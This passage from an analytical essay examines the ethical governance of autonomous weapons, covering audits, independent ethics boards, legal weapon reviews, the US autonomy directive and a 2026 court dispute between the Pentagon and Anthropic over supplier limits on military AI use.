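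The ministry must next choose how to involve stakeholders. In a consultative approach, it hears from townspeople and pilots, and experts then do the ethical analysis. In a dialogical approach, the townspeople and pilots take part in the analysis and help reach its conclusion. Wider participation makes the result easier to justify to the people it affects, but it is harder to organise well, and participants need information about the weapon that may be secret. The ministry also has to decide whether people who helped write the guidance share the blame if it fails.

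Accountability can serve four goals: making people comply with standards, making them report what they did, letting others examine their conduct, and imposing consequences. Checks before a weapon enters service help most with compliance. Public reports afterwards do more to build openness and trust, but come too late to prevent the first mistake.

An organisation planning an audit chooses what to measure and who measures it. Auditors can easily count the share of test rockets that an interceptor stops, but they would find it harder to quantify whether its operators make real decisions, so a purely numerical audit would tend to favour design B. Internal auditors have better access to the system, while external ones have less reason to be lenient. Blanchard and colleagues note that the Defense Innovation Unit wants teams to plan audits during development but expects them to carry the audits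 out only after deployment, when changing the design usually costs much more.

The last area is transparency. An organisation can reveal how a system works, how people developed it, or both. An inquiry into a shot-down airliner would need the development record to find out who chose the threshold and why. Military secrecy limits both kinds of disclosure. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a ministry that cannot publish the details should at least publish its criteria for withholding them. Outsiders could then debate the criteria but could not check whether officials had followed them.

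### An independent ethics board

In *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024) propose that an independent board interpret an institution's principles, so that engineers do not have to do so alone. Its members would include experts in AI, military ethics, law and defence. Defence institutions, technology providers, civil society and organisations such as the International Committee of the Red Cross would also have seats. The board would work in three steps:

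1. It decides how finely to divide the system's life into stages.
2. It interprets the principles to produce requirements for each stage.
3. It sets criteria for balancing the principles in a particular context.

Taddeo and colleagues give several reasons for independence. People inside a project may pick whichever reading of a principle suits them. Employees who have to interpret principles alone may lack the expertise or time to do it well. Staff may also take ethics more seriously if they can rely on outsiders who are not just defending the institution.

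One can test the method on design B. Suppose that the ministry must give operators either four or ten seconds to veto a shot, and that trials produce these results:

| | Four seconds | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Rockets stopped | 98% | 90% |
| Mistaken shots vetoed | 20% | 60% |

In the first step, the board might consider testing, training, use and software updates separately, because the veto time could change in any of these stages. In the second, it might require tests with tired operators and several alarms at once, and require commanders to record which setting they used. These steps would improve on a worksheet whose only question is whether the team has defined its tasks.

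The third step is harder. Suppose that in one month attackers fire 100 rockets and the system mistakes one aircraft for a rocket. With four seconds, two rockets get through and the expected number of aircraft shot down is 0.8. With ten seconds, the figures are ten rockets and 0.4 aircraft. With the shorter time, the system therefore stops eight more rockets but is expected to shoot down 0.4 more aircraft, a ratio of 20 extra rockets stopped for each extra aircraft shot down. In a quiet month with two rockets and one such mistake, the ratio is only 0.4.

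The board can easily recommend ten seconds for quiet months, because hardly anyone would shoot down an aircraft to stop less than half a rocket. For months of heavy attack, it has to decide whether 20 rockets are worse than one lost aircraft. The board reaches that question through the three steps but cannot settle it with them. Taddeo and colleagues hope members will settle it by following Jürgen Habermas's discourse ethics, in which people consider each other's interests rationally and look for a rule whose effects everyone could accept as fair. The townspeople and the airlines might agree on ten seconds if the ministry also built shelters and rerouted flights. If they do not, the board needs another way to decide, and a vote would bring back the problems of majority rule.

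I think the board would still be an improvement, because the decision-makers would be identifiable and would have heard both sides. But much depends on who appoints its members and whether the ministry can overrule them. Taddeo and colleagues rely on civil society and humanitarian organisations to represent non-combatants, but their minimum list includes nobody to represent enemy soldiers. This omission matters little for an interceptor but a great deal for a drone that might attack someone trying to surrender.

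### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires states that have joined the treaty to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons under its own policy. In the Australian method, the contractor's assurance plan supplies information for the Article 36 review, so the ethical and legal work can begin before the design is fixed.

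A legal review is useful for ruling out options. Lawyers would reject a weapon that could not distinguish soldiers from civilians in its intended use. They can also approve a design with conditions. For example, they might allow design C, which fires by itself within preset limits, only in closed airspace. But if A, B and C are all lawful, the review does not determine which one the ministry should build. The lawyers' approval may also go out of date if the system keeps learning.

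### The US directive on autonomy in weapons

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, annotates the revised text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that this does not require a human to approve each attack. A commander who studies the situation and decides to activate an autonomous weapon may have exercised enough judgement. All three versions of the interceptor could therefore comply.

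Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of this review "in cases of urgent military need" (Breaking Defense, 2023). After the 2023 revision, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic noted that nobody appeared ever to have used the review. Breaking Defense suggests that either no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to need it, or officials had waived it every time. The first explanation would be harmless, but the second would mean that the safeguard had never worked, and outsiders cannot tell which is correct.

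Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the directive's waivers and the ambiguity of its main terms. According to Lawfare, some officials instead saw the 2012 version as a bureaucratic barrier to building autonomous weapons at all. The directive is deliberately vague about how much human judgement it requires. The US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level depends on where and how an army uses the weapon, and the Patriot shootdowns support this. But a commander can comply with a vague standard in good faith and still give human judgement very little weight.

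Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The Pentagon's directive treats a weapon as only semi-autonomous if an operator has selected a specific group of targets, but it is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the group. If it may, the drones could be exempt from the extra scrutiny that autonomous weapons receive, even though no human has judged the new situation. A definition can thus settle a conflict between military effectiveness and human judgement without anyone weighing the two.

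The 2023 text was still in force in July 2026, but a White House memorandum had ordered the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days. That deadline fell in October at the latest, so anyone relying on the 2023 wording needs to check whether it has been revised. The defence secretary must notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change and report to them every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a committee's attempt to go further, though committee approval does not make the rules law. Unless Congress writes the directive's requirements into law, the executive branch can loosen them on its own.

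### Why good methods often go unused

In her 2023 review, Boshuijzen-van Burken found no published case of anyone applying all of value sensitive design to an autonomous system. Her later survey of Australians came closer, but nobody built and tested the submarine or the drone. Cummings's Tomahawk study covered an operator's interface rather than an autonomous weapon. Armies may have done more in secret, but only their own designers could learn from that work.

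Secrecy also makes some of the proposed remedies harder to use. An ethics board needs members who are trusted by the public and cleared to see classified designs, and few people are both. An external auditor who finds a serious fault may be unable to tell anyone outside the ministry.

Slow procurement is another obstacle. Blanchard and colleagues point out that armed forces tend to buy equipment in a long sequence of fixed steps, while software developers revise their work in short cycles. Value sensitive design also relies on revision. If the next version is fifteen years away, the engineers who understood the first may have retired or left. Hawley learned where Patriot's automatic mode came from because a contractor's engineer happened to tell him. A written record of each design decision would be more dependable than relying on engineers' memories.

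Governments also fear that a rival will move faster. In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that the command is meant to address an acquisition system that cannot keep pace with technology. Vincent (2026) describes guidance that followed two months later in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Faster buying could help with the previous problem, since the same engineers might still be there for the next version. It could also leave too little time for tests and audits, particularly if officials treat these as the easiest steps to cut.

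In *Seven Barriers to The Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026), Toffert, Klotz and colleagues argue that such obstacles make one another worse. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI ethics in defence faces a paradox* (2026) summarises the study, which draws on more than 1,000 publications. The seven barriers include structural problems in governance, unclear concepts, strategic pressures, and a lack of skills and dedicated funding. A ministry that removes one barrier may run into another. For example, it could hire ethicists to advise on the interceptor but then find that no rule gives them access to the design or requires engineers to answer them.

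Toffert and colleagues recommend more coherent systems of governance, dedicated staff and funding, and ethical oversight throughout a system's life. The advice is sensible, but publications are better evidence of which obstacles people write about than of how often each one has made a weapon worse. The advice also depends on governments wanting to overcome the barriers. The same institute's project page, *The Ethics of AI in Defence*, lists public narratives that put military superiority ahead of ethics as one of the obstacles, and money and expertise will do little to change those narratives.

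### Should suppliers set limits?

A company that supplies technology to an army can try to settle a value conflict by prohibiting certain uses of its product. In 2026 this led to a public fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later asked the companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its policies but refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It opposed the surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current AI was not reliable enough for them. The company was therefore defending a minimum standard of reliability for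 weapons, which later models might meet, rather than a permanent moral limit.

In late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a military supply chain risk. As of April, the Pentagon was not publicly known to have put Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon, so the dispute was about who could decide future uses.

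Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different results because Hegseth had designated it under two different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. Morse wrote on 20 November that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

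The government's best argument is about democratic authority, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". If four suppliers each set limits, a commander might have to remember which limits apply to which product. The next company to claim a veto might also use it to protect its business abroad rather than civilians.

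The majority on the appeals court also took seriously the practical risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on. If the interceptor stopped working during an attack because its manufacturer disapproved of how the ministry was using it, townspeople could die.

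On the other side, suppliers may know better than their customers how their systems fail. Simpson and Müller would blame engineers who build a weapon below the required standard, but it would be unfair to blame engineers for a use they had no right to refuse. There is also no treaty on autonomous weapons, and the executive can rewrite its own directive, so "all lawful purposes" may include uses that many people consider reckless. A supplier's refusal gives others time to object to such uses, although the army may buy from a less careful competitor instead.

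ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who did not think the law allowed the government to blacklist a company for "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". A restriction that a customer knows about beforehand is very different from a hidden switch. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Engineers who expect such punishment may keep quiet about faults that officials need to know about.

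The courts are deciding whether the government may exclude Anthropic, but their ruling will not settle who should set limits on weapons. In my view, a supplier should be free to refuse a use and explain why, but it should state its conditions before the contract begins and should not be able to disable a weapon during an operation. The government should set the limits that bind every supplier, preferably through legislation, because people can contest a law in public and it also applies to less scrupulous companies. Anthropic's claim about reliability is partly factual, so independent testers could examine it without trusting the seller or the buyer. They could measure how often a model picks the wrong target, but someone with public authority would still have to decide what error rate is acceptable.
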